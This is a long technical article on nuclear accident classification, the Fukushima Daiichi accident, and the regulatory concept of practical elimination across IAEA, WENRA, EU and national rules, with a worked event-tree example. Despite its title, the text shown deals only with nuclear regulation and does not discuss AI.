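# Practical elimination and beyond-design-basis requirements in nuclear regulation after Fukushima, and their use for catastrophic AI risk

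## How reactor accidents are classed, and what happened at Fukushima

Regulators class accidents at nuclear power plants by how likely they are and how much radioactive material they could release. A plant must withstand the more likely accidents without serious damage. For the worst accidents, those with an early or very large release, European regulators have asked since the 1990s for "practical elimination", which means the designer must show that the accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011 led regulators to put more weight on a second demand, that plants also cope with events more severe than their design assumes. People have only recently begun to ask whether regulators could make the same two demands of companies that build advanced AI.

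### Decay heat, core melt and containment

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, and operators cannot stop it. Water, usually moved by electric pumps, has to keep carrying the heat to the sea, a river or the air, which engineers call the ultimate heat sink.

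If the cooling stops, the water around the fuel boils off, exposing the top of the fuel. The temperature climbs, the metal tubes that hold the fuel (the cladding) fail, and eventually the fuel itself melts, which is called a core melt. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* classes an accident as severe once the core is damaged, and many regulators take damage to begin when the cladding reaches 1,200 °C. Hot cladding also reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can explode once it mixes with air.

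In a typical water-cooled reactor, four barriers separate the radioactive material from the outside world: the solid fuel, its cladding, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment, a sealed building or vessel around all of these. A core melt destroys the first two barriers and may also break through the steel vessel. The size of the release then depends mostly on the containment. The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, but little radioactive material escaped because the containment held. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 had no full containment.

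### Five levels of defence

Since any barrier can fail, designers put protections in series, each meant to work when the one before it does not. They call this principle defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which states agree on nuclear safety standards, counts five levels. The classic statement is the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), written by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group and usually cited by engineers as INSAG-12. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels. The examples below come from Fukushima Daiichi, as described in the IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

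| Level | Aim | Example at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Buildings and pipework with large margins against earthquake shaking |
| 2 | Catch abnormal operation before it turns into an accident | Sensors that detect ground motion and trigger an automatic shutdown |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Diesel generators that start when the grid supply fails |
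| 4 | Control worse accidents and protect the containment | Vents, added in the 1990s, that relieve pressure in the containment |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Evacuation of the surrounding towns |

Level 4 was a later addition that took shape after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when experts knew enough about core melts to design for them, according to *The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020) by IRSN, the French public institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety. IRSN also separates the levels by who is responsible for them. On levels 1 to 4, the company applying for a licence must demonstrate that its provisions meet the safety objectives. The utility and the government share responsibility for level 5, where their duty is essentially to provide suitable means rather than to guarantee a result.

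Five levels give much more protection than one only if a single cause cannot defeat several of them. INSAG-12 called for special attention to hazards that could do so, naming fire, flooding and earthquakes. It also said that having the other levels in place did not justify running a plant with one missing.

### The design basis and what lies beyond it

Level 3 equipment is sized for the design basis, the set of events and hazard levels that a plant must withstand under conservative rules. Designers size each safety system for the accident that would demand the most of it. They make pessimistic assumptions, including further failures beyond the event that starts the accident. The design basis includes natural hazards up to a set level. The sea walls at Fukushima Daiichi, for example, could stop a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres.

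A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than anything in that set, or combines failures that the designers had considered only one at a time. INSAG-12 described such accidents as very unlikely but still called for operators to have procedures and training for them. By then, some operating plants had also added equipment to deal with them. The IAEA has since required designers to account for some of these events, which it calls design extension conditions. This change came with its 2012 design requirements, according to the IAEA's *Draft Safety Guide DS508* (2022).

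Engineers examine all these accidents in two ways. If a plant loses its grid connection, for example, a deterministic analysis takes the loss as given and uses accepted engineering calculations to work out whether temperatures and pressures stay within set limits, regardless of how often the grid fails. A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) estimates how often the grid fails, how often each protection then fails too, and how often the combination ends in a damaged core. A Level 1 PSA stops at core damage, a Level 2 PSA goes on to releases from the containment, and a Level 3 PSA goes on to the harm outside. These levels are unrelated to the levels of defence.

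INSAG-12 treated deterministic and probabilistic methods as complementary, with the results of each helping to choose the events studied with the other. A deterministic analysis gives no protection against an event that nobody thought to include. A probabilistic safety assessment can also leave out such an event, or include it at a frequency so low that nobody acts on it.

### A worked event tree

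A PSA usually uses an event tree, which starts from one initiating event and branches at each protection according to whether it works or fails. The round numbers here are illustrative and don't describe a real plant.

Suppose a plant loses its grid supply once every 20 years on average (0.05 times a year). Its diesel generators should then take over, but they fail one time in 500 (0.002). If they fail, the plant has no alternating current, a condition called station blackout. It still has a pump that runs on steam from the reactor, but once in 20 blackouts (0.05) the pump fails to keep the core covered until power returns.

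| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.05 × 0.998 = 0.0499 | No damage |
| Fail | Works | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.000095 | Blackout, core survives |
| Fail | Fails | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.000005 | Core melt |

The tree gives a core melt frequency of once in 200,000 years of operation. In a full PSA, analysts repeat this calculation for every initiating event they have listed, such as a pipe break or fire, and add up the results.

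Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes into account the failures before it. The 0.05 for the steam-driven pump must be the probability that it fails during a blackout, not on an ordinary day. Suppose a once-in-10,000-year flood would disable both the generators and the batteries that control the pump. This common-cause failure adds the flood's full 0.0001 a year, because nothing else has to fail, and the total rises from 0.000005 to 0.000105, which is 21 times as high. If the analysts leave the flood off their list, their answer remains one in 200,000 years, and they cannot detect the omission from the arithmetic.

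### The targets of 1999

INSAG-12 set numerical targets for these calculations. Severe core damage should happen less than about once in 10,000 years of operation per plant (10⁻⁴ a year) at existing plants, and once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year) at future ones. INSAG-12 added that accident management and mitigation "could" make large releases that require quick action outside the plant at least ten times rarer than severe core damage, but it did not set this as a separate limit. For future plants, it also called for the practical elimination of accident sequences that lead to large early releases.

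These were the views of an expert group. The IAEA's Board of Governors had not adopted them, and the foreword stated that they were not a safety standard. Formal IAEA standards are widely applied but do not bind states either, according to the foreword to the IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024).

If 500 reactors each just met the target of one in 10,000 a year, severe core damage would occur somewhere in the world about every 20 years. *Nuclear Safety* makes the same calculation for the Rasmussen report, an American study of the 1970s that put core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. With roughly 500 reactors worldwide, that meant one melt every 40 years. This rate was higher than people had tacitly assumed, and it persuaded specialists to study severe accidents separately from the design basis.

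Counting accidents cannot confirm such a target either. By 1999 the world's power reactors had run for about 8,700 reactor-years in total. At the target rate, one event would be expected in 10,000 reactor-years, but several cores had already been damaged. The IAEA's advisory group acknowledged those cases but judged, from many safety assessments, that improvements made since then had lowered the likelihood. So the evidence that plants met the target was itself largely calculation, and it could be no more complete than the lists of events it was based on.

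### The accident of 11 March 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on the north-east coast of Japan. Units 1, 2 and 3 were at full power when an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck offshore at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for refuelling and maintenance. As designed, the three running reactors shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started after the earthquake cut every power line from the grid. The shaking was stronger than the designers had estimated, but the IAEA found no sign that it had done notable damage to safety equipment.

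The first tsunami waves arrived about 40 minutes later, and the sea walls held them back. About ten minutes after that, another wave ran up to 14 or 15 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, which most of the diesel generators needed for cooling, and flooded the buildings behind them. Only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators, at Unit 6, kept running. Two others seem to have escaped the water but were useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. This left Units 1 to 5 in station blackout.

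The plant could in principle get through an eight-hour blackout on its batteries. But at Units 1, 2 and 4 the flood also reached the batteries and electrical panels, and those units lost direct current within 10 to 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors, and they had no procedure for losing alternating and direct current at once.

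Unit 1 lost its cooling first. Its condenser could cool the reactor without pumps, but the operators had shut it off just before the wave, following their procedure for limiting the cooling rate, and they could not restart it. The steam-driven pumps at the other two reactors ran well beyond the four hours they were designed for. Unit 3's lasted about 20 hours, and another emergency pump then kept the core cool for 14 more. Unit 2's lasted nearly three days.

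Fire engines could have supplied water in the meantime, but only at low pressure, and the reactors stayed at high pressure unless someone opened their relief valves, which needed electric power. At Unit 3, workers collected batteries from cars to operate the valves, and the core went more than four hours without cooling.

The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Steam raised the pressure in all three containments close to or beyond their design limits. Workers vented Units 1 and 3, deliberately releasing radioactive gas to protect the structure, but could not open the vents at Unit 2. All three containments eventually failed. Nitrogen had kept hydrogen from burning inside the containments, but the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings and exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March, Unit 3 on 14 March and Unit 4 on 15 March. The blast at Unit 1 damaged a seawater line and a temporary power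 supply that crews had finished connecting minutes earlier.

The government ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave on the evening of 11 March. It widened the zone to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening, and on 15 March it told everyone 20 to 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and many had still not returned four years later. Outside power reached Units 1 and 2 again on 20 March, nine days after the blackout began.

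Unit 5 also lost all its alternating current, but its core survived. Its operators had more time because they still had battery power and the reactor had been shut down before the earthquake. Nearly a decade earlier, TEPCO had also installed a cable link between Units 5 and 6 for managing accidents beyond the design basis. Within about 16 and a half hours, the link was carrying power from Unit 6's one working generator. TEPCO had built such links only between pairs of units, however, so Units 1 to 4 could not draw on the generator in the same way.

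A single flood had disabled equipment at levels 1, 2 and 3 of defence in depth at once. The level 4 measures then failed because operators lacked instruments, control power and usable procedures. The IAEA attributed part of this to earlier analyses that had missed the plant's weakness to flooding. The PSAs had left out flooding inside the buildings and relied on optimistic assumptions about what operators could do in an emergency. TEPCO's own trial calculations had already produced a tsunami about as high as the real one. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General, pointed to a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable".

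Regulators cannot require designers to protect against every possible accident. IRSN notes that where large amounts of radioactive material sit beside enough energy to disperse them, no set of protections can keep the consequences acceptable in every case. Some accidents have to be ruled out by argument, and the argument can be wrong, as it was when Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible. Regulators therefore had to decide which accidents a designer may rule out, on what proof, and what must already be in place at the plant in case that judgement is wrong.

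## What practical elimination requires, and of whom

In the early 1990s, French and German authorities considered which accidents a designer may rule out while setting safety objectives for the pressurised water reactors that both countries expected to run in the next century. They wanted the new reactors to withstand a core melt, which looked feasible for most core melts. In a few cases, though, a violent explosion or a sudden surge in the chain reaction could break the containment almost at once, and nobody could propose realistic equipment that would keep the release small.

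The authorities required designers to eliminate these accidents, but added the word "practically" because, as IRSN explains, nobody can strictly prove that an accident is eliminated unless it is physically impossible, and anything that relies on a pump or a valve has some chance of failing. "Practically eliminated" came to mean that the applicant takes all reasonable measures and the safety authority agrees that the accident is, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. IRSN adds that such agreements hold only for a limited time, because they rest on the knowledge and techniques available when they are made.

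### How "large early" became "early or large"

The phrase first appeared in the joint objectives of 1993. The *Technical Guidelines*, which a French advisory committee and German experts adopted in 2000, applied it to particular accidents. If the core melts while the reactor is still at high pressure, the vessel can burst and spray molten fuel into the containment, so designers had to exclude that case. The plant still had to withstand a core melt at low pressure, with releases small enough that the public would need only very limited protective measures.

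The IAEA's advisory group took up the idea in INSAG-10 (1996) and again in INSAG-12. In November 2010 the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) made it part of safety objective O3 for new plants, and explained the objective at length in *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013). The IAEA wrote practical elimination into its design requirements, SSR-2/1, in 2012. EU governments then adopted the underlying objective in *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014). In February 2015 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, including Euratom, endorsed the same objective in the Vienna Declaration.

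| Text | Releases that new plants must exclude or avoid | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| INSAG-10 (1996) | Large releases caused by early containment failure | Expert advice |
| INSAG-12 (1999) | Large early releases | Expert advice |
| *Technical Guidelines* (2000) | Large early releases after a core melt | Guidance for new French and German reactors |
| WENRA objective O3 (2010) | Early or large releases after a core melt | Shared position of national regulators |
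| SSR-2/1, as revised in 2016 | Early or large releases | Standard that states may adopt |
| Directive 2014/87/Euratom (2014) | Early releases and large releases | Binding on EU members |
| Vienna Declaration (2015) | Early releases, and releases large enough to need long-term protective measures | Political commitment |

Under the wording of the 1990s, designers had to exclude a release only if it was both large and early. Since 2010, they have had to exclude a release that is either. Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi illustrates the difference. Its cooling failed nearly two days after the last evacuation order, so a release from it was not early for people who had already left, but many of them could not go home for years.

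WENRA published O3 four months before the Fukushima accident and had done most of the work on its 2013 report by then. So the accident cannot have been the source of the wider wording, though it helped turn the objective into law.

### The test and the releases it applies to

In its 2024 guide on practical elimination, the IAEA prefers that designers prove an accident sequence is physically impossible. They may argue that it is "extremely unlikely to arise" only where they cannot prove this.

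The IAEA applies practical elimination only to accident sequences whose consequences can't be mitigated by reasonably practicable measures. If a designer could add a cooling system that keeps the containment intact after a core melt, they should add it, and can't omit it by arguing that a core melt is improbable. Practical elimination also doesn't remove the need for emergency planning around the plant.

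The condition guards against applicants claiming practical elimination to save money. Once a designer has shown that a sequence is practically eliminated, WENRA does not expect the design to include any means of limiting its consequences, so the applicant avoids the cost of that equipment. IRSN has said that it would not accept in advance any use of the concept outside the core melt and fuel pool accidents that lead to large early releases. It was particularly wary of applicants who might invoke the concept for accidents against which they had provided no mitigation.

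The IAEA calls a release early if people outside the plant need protection but the protective actions are unlikely to be fully effective in time. Whether a release is early therefore depends on how long people nearby need to get to safety as well as on what happens inside the reactor. If a containment fails six hours after the core melts, the release could be early beside a town with one road out but not at a remote site where everyone can leave in two hours. For this reason, some countries define an early release separately for each site.

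A large release is one for which protective actions limited in time and area would not be enough. The IAEA sets no numerical threshold for either kind of release. Regulators in some countries treat a release as large when it is much bigger than the releases they would accept from a core melt that the plant is designed to control. Others have set limits on the release and targets for how often an accident may happen.

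WENRA has come closer to a number by describing what "limited" protective actions would look like. Its design goals cover the core melts that a new plant must be able to control:

- Nobody more than about 3 kilometres from the plant should need to evacuate.
- Nobody more than about 5 kilometres away should need to shelter indoors or take iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid.
- Nobody should have to move away permanently.
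- Farm produce from beyond the 5-kilometre zone should generally be fit to eat after the first year.

At Fukushima both zones reached at least six times as far. WENRA added that emergency planners should not use its distances as planning zones. Planners usually draw larger zones because they have to allow for some of the plant's protections failing.

In October 2008 WENRA's members asked their working group on reactors to look at quantitative safety goals that would complement the qualitative ones. The objectives they adopted two years later were qualitative, and in 2017 WENRA still had no target for the frequency of core damage or large releases. WENRA explained in its 2013 report that common limits on doses and contamination are hard to set because countries calculate the consequences of a release with different models and assumptions, so the same accident could meet the limits in one country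 and exceed them in another.

### Who has to comply

IAEA standards bind the IAEA itself, and they bind states only in operations that the IAEA assists. Elsewhere, a standard takes effect when a national regulator adopts it. The IAEA uses "shall" in its requirements and "should" in its guides. SSR-2/1 contains requirements, and the 2024 guide contains recommendations on how to meet them, mainly for new water-cooled plants on land.

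The Vienna Declaration is weaker than a treaty. Switzerland had proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The United States and several other states opposed this, so the parties settled for a declaration they could all accept.

The EU directive has legal force, but it works through national law. Article 8a obliges each member state to require that nuclear installations be designed, built and run with the objective of preventing accidents and avoiding early and large releases. The article covers power plants, research reactors, enrichment plants and spent fuel stores. Member states without nuclear installations are exempt.

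The words "practical elimination" do not appear in Article 8a. The drafters took its substance from objective O3, according to WENRA's *Article 8a of the EU Nuclear Safety Directive* (2017), but left out the method of proof. A country can therefore comply with the directive without using the term, and IRSN reports that WENRA's members accept this. When the European Commission (2022) reviewed how states had carried out the directive, every member state reported a national framework, but the frameworks varied in scope and detail.

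Within each country, the directive gives prime responsibility for safety to the company that holds the licence. This responsibility covers the work of its contractors, and the company cannot delegate it. The regulator examines the company's safety demonstration and can suspend or revoke the licence.

### New plants and old ones

The objective in Article 8a applies in full to installations that receive their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For those licensed earlier, countries must use it as a reference for the "timely implementation of reasonably practicable safety improvements". The licence holder must reassess the plant's safety at least every ten years and look for such improvements.

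The cut-off date classifies plants by when their construction was authorised, regardless of their design. France authorised construction of the Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007, so the directive treats it as an existing plant, even though its designers had worked with practical elimination from the start.

WENRA's reading of "reasonably practicable" requires the operator to compare the plant with the standards for a new one, list the shortfalls, and propose a way to close each. The operator may leave a shortfall open only if it shows that the effort would be clearly disproportionate to the gain in safety. The larger the shortfall, the more rigorous this demonstration must be. WENRA's 2013 definition used a phrase from British law, "grossly disproportionate". WENRA left that definition out of its 2014 requirements for existing plants because some members weren't sure how the wording would fit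 their own legal systems.

The best safety measure depends partly on how long it takes to install and how long the plant will keep running. WENRA gives the example of a reactor that will close in five years and has weak cooling by modern standards. A permanent automatic cooling system might be better engineering, but if it takes four years to build, it would protect the plant for only one year. A mobile system that staff can have ready in six months may reduce the risk more over the plant's remaining life, even though it is less capable.

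Regulators in some countries will consider an operator's argument that a measure costs too much for what it achieves. Regulators in others ignore cost, although a court might consider it if the operator sued. WENRA advises caution with cost-benefit calculations in this area because the estimates for large releases are so uncertain. Lack of funds does not excuse an operator from making a reasonable improvement.

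Some shortfalls will remain at existing plants. Designers of new reactors can put a structure beneath the vessel to catch and cool a molten core, but the IAEA acknowledges that there can be constraints on adding one to an operating plant. It also notes that some older plants may have measures against events such as a break in the reactor vessel that no one has shown to be sufficient to claim practical elimination. After Fukushima, WENRA (2023) set out to check how its members had applied their revised requirements at a representative sample of existing plants. Its 2017 guidance accepted that a gap between the oldest and newest reactors was likely to persist.

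### National differences

The Technical Guidelines and WENRA both rejected the idea that an applicant could prove practical elimination merely by showing that an accident's frequency falls below a cut-off value. But countries still differ on which accidents the concept covers. WENRA's *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, published in 2019, sorts the scenarios into three types:

| Type | What happens | Example |
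|---|---|---|
| I | The initiating event itself leads directly to severe fuel damage and early failure of the containment | The reactor vessel bursts |
| II | The core melts, and the melt sets off something that breaks the containment early | Hydrogen explodes |
| III | The core melts, and the containment fails late | Pressure builds up because nothing removes the heat |

Every WENRA country applies practical elimination to types I and II, but only some apply it to type III. IRSN leaves type III out because a slow failure gives operators time to act and is easier to predict, so designers can provide equipment against it and show that it is sufficient. IRSN wants them to do that instead of arguing that the failure won't happen. Regulators who include type III can point to the wording of O3, since a containment that bursts after three days may still cause a large release.

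In practice the two approaches may lead to similar plants. A system that removes heat from the containment can serve as mitigation in one country and as evidence for practical elimination in another. The IAEA's guide accommodates both. It lists late failures among the sequences to consider, but notes that reasonable technical means could mitigate some of them. A designer who relies on mitigation should show that it is effective and reliable enough.

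Numerical criteria differ more visibly. Finland's regulator, STUK, counts a release as too large if it contains more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a radioactive isotope that can make land unusable for decades. That is roughly a hundredth of what Fukushima Daiichi released into the air. The calculated frequency of such a release must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in two million years of operation. STUK's limit for core damage is 10⁻⁵ a year, so a plant that only just met it would need a containment that kept the release below the threshold in at least 95 of every 100 core melts.

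Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets its target in deaths instead of becquerels. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or through later cancers, it sets an upper level of 10⁻⁵ a year and an objective of 10⁻⁷. These are guidelines for inspectors, and an operator that meets them is still legally required to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. The EU directive no longer binds Britain, but the country remains a member of WENRA.

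The United States does not use practical elimination. American law requires adequate protection of the public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission manages the risk of severe accidents largely through probabilistic assessment. Its goals for new reactors are a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year and a large release frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year. The aim is therefore to keep the risk of a large release low, and applicants don't have to make a separate case that one has been excluded. The commission can order changes to an existing plant to secure adequate protection. For any further change, it generally has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Its requirements for events beyond the design basis, which it strengthened after Fukushima, come from a separate rule.

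### Six regulators and one design

A joint review of Nuward, a French small reactor design, tested how much these differences matter to a designer. The plant, developed by the utility EDF and its partners, was to have two pressurised water reactors of 170 megawatts each. Regulators from France, Finland and Czechia examined the early design between June 2022 and June 2023, and regulators from Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland joined for a second phase. *Nuward Joint Early Review* (2025), published in December, gives the conclusions of all six.

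The regulators found that most of their disagreements came from guidance and its interpretation rather than the requirements themselves. EDF's Nuward team, asked how the regulators' comments affected the design, identified no requirements that contradicted one another. But all six countries belong to both the EU and WENRA, so their laws were already similar. A review that included the American or Chinese regulator might have turned out differently. The review was also not a licensing decision. According to World Nuclear News, EDF announced in July 2024 that it would rework the design around proven technology. The regulators still completed their programme on the original version.

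Below the level of law, requirements sometimes differed widely. The six sort accidents into categories by expected frequency and limit the radiological consequences of each category, but the review found that both the frequencies and the limits differ greatly between countries. Only the Dutch regulator requires a Level 3 PSA, which estimates harm to people outside the plant. That requirement comes from a Dutch rule that also applies to other industries.

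All six expect two isolation devices, one inside the containment and one outside, on any pipe that passes through the containment wall and connects to the reactor's cooling circuit or the containment air. Such a pipe could let radioactive material bypass the containment. But they disagreed about whether a check valve, which lets fluid pass in only one direction, counts as one of the two. Eero Virtanen of STUK said the project had shown how different interpretations of safety requirements can affect a reactor's final design.

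The regulators also compared how they treat the spent fuel pool, where a plant keeps used fuel under water. Many plants have this pool outside the containment, so little would hold back the release if the water drained or boiled away and the fuel melted. Five of the six regulators expect the designer to show that such a melt is practically eliminated. Poland's regulator instead expects the safety demonstration to take the melt into account. A company selling one standard reactor in all six countries might therefore have to show that the melt is practically eliminated and, for Poland, also analyse its consequences.

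## Listing the accident sequences that must be excluded

The IAEA's demonstration that a plant excludes early and large releases starts with a list of the accidents that could cause one. Each entry is a sequence, meaning an initiating event, such as the loss of the grid connection, and the failures that follow it. A sequence belongs on the list if it could severely damage the fuel and leave nothing effective to hold back the radioactive material. WENRA includes fuel damage without melting, because a violent surge in the chain reaction can cause a release before any fuel has melted.

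Analysts compile this list without regard to likelihood. The IAEA warns designers against overlooking a phenomenon or accident condition because it is improbable. Dropping sequences as improbable at the start would mean assuming what the demonstration has to show.

### Searching from both ends

The IAEA recommends combining two searches. In the top-down search, analysts start from the containment and ask what could break it or let radioactive material bypass it, such as an explosion, a slow rise in pressure or an open hatch. IRSN extends this search to the pipework outside the containment that would carry radioactive water or gas during an accident.

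In the bottom-up search, analysts go through every sequence that could lead to a severe accident and work out what each would do to the containment. For example, the blackout in the event tree above ended in a core melt after the diesel generators and the steam-driven pump had failed. A Level 1 PSA stops there. In the bottom-up search, analysts also examine whether the reactor would still be at high pressure when the melt broke through the vessel, how much hydrogen the hot cladding would produce, and whether the containment's cooling system needs the power that the plant has lost. A single branch of the tree can lead to several ways of losing the containment.

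Each search makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, though neither would find a phenomenon that nobody knows about. Analysts working down from known phenomena may overlook a particular pipe in a particular plant, and analysts working up from initiating events may have left an event off their list.

Analysts have to run the searches for every normal operating mode, including startup, shutdown and refuelling, and for every building that holds nuclear fuel. They then sort the sequences they find into a manageable number of groups, each covered by a bounding case. Protection that is good enough for the bounding case is good enough for every sequence in its group.

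### Five kinds of sequence

The IAEA sorts the sequences into five groups. In one group, the initiating event, such as the reactor vessel bursting or a sudden surge in the chain reaction, destroys the core and threatens the containment almost at once. In pressurised water reactors, boron dissolved in the cooling water restrains the reaction by absorbing neutrons. If a slug of water with too little boron reached the core, the power could jump fast enough to destroy the fuel and its cladding. WENRA notes that such an event can take the plant straight from level 1 of defence in depth to level 4, and it applies its most stringent standard of proof to these cases.

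In another group, the core melts first and a violent event then breaks the containment. Molten fuel that drops into water can boil it quickly enough to cause a steam explosion. The IAEA says that, despite a good deal of research, this risk cannot be fully eliminated for every accident in which melt might fall into water. This group also includes early hydrogen explosions and melt spraying out of the reactor vessel at high pressure.

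A containment that survives all this can still fail much later. If nothing removes the heat, steam from the molten core raises the pressure until the building fails. Hydrogen can also cause a late failure because it can accumulate over time, and carbon monoxide may add to it if the melt attacks concrete.

In a bypass, radioactive material goes around an intact containment. In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thin tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The steam leaves the containment through large pipes, so radioactive gas can escape by the same route if a tube breaks and the core melts. The broken tube can be a cause of the accident or a result of it. The IAEA also counts a core melt as a bypass if it happens while the containment is open for maintenance or refuelling.

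The remaining group is severe damage to used fuel in the storage pool, which may have no containment around it at all.

### Limiting a release or excluding it

For each accident sequence on the list, such as a core melting through the floor, the designer has to decide whether reasonable equipment can limit the release or whether the sequence must be excluded.

If molten fuel escapes from the reactor vessel, it lands on the base mat, the thick concrete slab under the reactor. The heat breaks down the concrete, giving off hydrogen, carbon monoxide and other gases, and the melt sinks into the slab. Unless cooled, the melt may go all the way through.

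Engineers have developed two ways to stop this. One is to flood the outside of the vessel so that the melt never gets out. The other is a core catcher, a structure beneath the vessel that holds the melt while water cools it. Designers often flood the catcher only after most of the melt has arrived, to avoid a steam explosion. Both methods produce a lot of steam, so the plant also needs a system to remove heat from the containment. According to the IAEA, this system should be as independent as practicable of those used in more frequent accidents.

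A measure that limits one accident sequence can create another that must be excluded. In some boiling water reactors, the melt would fall into a pool below the vessel, which would cool and solidify it. The designers of those plants have to prove from the physics that a steam explosion in the pool could not break the containment. Analysts therefore have to revisit the list whenever the design changes.

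IRSN would not call melting through the base mat "practically eliminated", because a core catcher makes the accident manageable. For the EPR, the reactor type built at Flamanville, EDF Energy similarly treats low-pressure core melts separately from the large early releases it describes as practically eliminated.

Some other regulators do apply the term to melting through the base mat, and WENRA included it among its examples in 2013. *Core melt stabilization concepts for existing and future LWRs*, a conference paper on water-cooled reactors, gives a reason to take such slow failures seriously. The paper says that late failures have less severe immediate consequences than early ones, but concludes that the prolonged release would not be consistent with long-term radiological targets.

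Both sides may therefore ask for the same core catcher, but they differ in what the designer has to show. Under IRSN's approach, the designer assumes that the core melts, shows that the catcher holds it, and calculates the remaining release. Under the other approach, the designer uses the catcher as evidence that a melt-through is extremely unlikely.

Some bypass sequences may also come off the exclusion list. If enough of the radioactive material would naturally be trapped along the escape path, the release may be small enough to meet the safety goal. The designer then has to give evidence that the release would be that small, instead of evidence that the sequence has been practically eliminated.

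### The French cases and the storage pool

IRSN names four situations that could lead to large releases from a French water-cooled reactor: a core melt in which the containment fails, one in which it is bypassed, one that happens while it is open, and melting of used fuel in the pool or during handling. The table splits the first into two because IRSN treats sudden and slow failures differently.

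| Situation | Can the designer limit the release? | IRSN's position |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts and the containment fails suddenly | No realistic equipment would do it | Exclude |
| Core melts and the containment fails slowly | Yes, because operators have some time to act | Limit |
| Core melts and the release bypasses the containment | Not where the release would be large and early | Exclude |
| Core melts while the containment is open | No, because the plant can't always keep it closed | Exclude |
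| Used fuel melts in the pool or during handling | Technically conceivable, but French pools are outside the containment | Exclude |

Crews have to open the containment for some work during shutdown, and the IAEA notes that in many designs they might not be able to close the equipment hatches before a release began. The designer therefore has to prevent severe fuel damage while the containment is open.

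The storage pool differs in that a designer could put it inside the containment. France chose not to, reasoning that accidents in the pool develop relatively slowly and staff can get into the building to deal with them. IRSN says this choice has so far been considered acceptable. But with the pool outside the containment, nothing would limit the release if the fuel melted, so melting has to be excluded.

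By a rough calculation, such an accident could take days to develop. If 1,000 tonnes of water at 40 °C covered fuel giving off 5 megawatts of heat and cooling stopped, the water would take about 14 hours to start boiling and about five more days to boil away. If crews had just moved a whole core into the pool and the heat was 15 megawatts, the water would boil away in less than two days instead of nearly six. These figures are illustrative and assume that the pool doesn't leak. A cracked pool could lose its water much sooner.

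Excluding the accident therefore comes down to keeping the fuel under water. The IAEA asks for:

- a pool structure that can withstand all conceivable hazards from inside and outside the plant
- a design that prevents water from siphoning out through the pipework
- cooling reliable enough to rule out a loss lasting as long as the water takes to boil off
- reliable instruments to show the water level
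- reliable means of replacing lost water.

Crews should also avoid moving heavy loads, such as fuel transport casks, above the stored fuel, because a dropped cask could crush it.

The IAEA wants designers to exclude the uncovering of the fuel even when the pool is inside the containment. It points out that a large number of fuel assemblies could produce a great deal of hydrogen, and that molten fuel would easily penetrate the pool's liner. Either could eventually lead to a large release. WENRA allows an exception if the designer can demonstrate that melting fuel in an enclosed pool would not cause a large or early release.

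### Where the list goes wrong

The most obvious fault is a missing sequence. A reviewer can check that every sequence in the Level 2 PSA that ends in a large release is on the list. IRSN values PSAs here because they can reveal combinations of failures that deterministic analysis has missed, such as several systems losing the same power supply. For bypasses, the IAEA expects the designer to review every pipe, cable and hatch that passes through the containment wall, and a reviewer can compare that review with the drawings. Comparing the list with the PSA won't reveal a sequence missing from both, so a reviewer also has to examine the initiating events that the PSA started from. The PSAs for Fukushima Daiichi, for example, had left out flooding inside the buildings.

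Some sequences are easy to miss because they fall into more than one group. In certain reactors the control rods melt before the fuel does. If operators then tried to save the core by refilling the vessel with boron-free water, the chain reaction could restart in the fuel still standing. An analyst who looked for power surges only in an undamaged core would miss this sequence.

Lists of accident sequences also commonly omit shutdown states. An accident during shutdown can be worse than one at full power, even though decay heat is greatest just after a reactor stops, because the containment may be open, the whole core may be in the storage pool, and, as WENRA notes, equipment for controlling a severe accident may be out of service. Hazards can also occur during a shutdown. Units 4 and 5 at Fukushima Daiichi were both shut down when they lost all alternating current. A reviewer can set out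 the list as a grid of operating modes against fuel locations and ask for an explanation of each empty cell.

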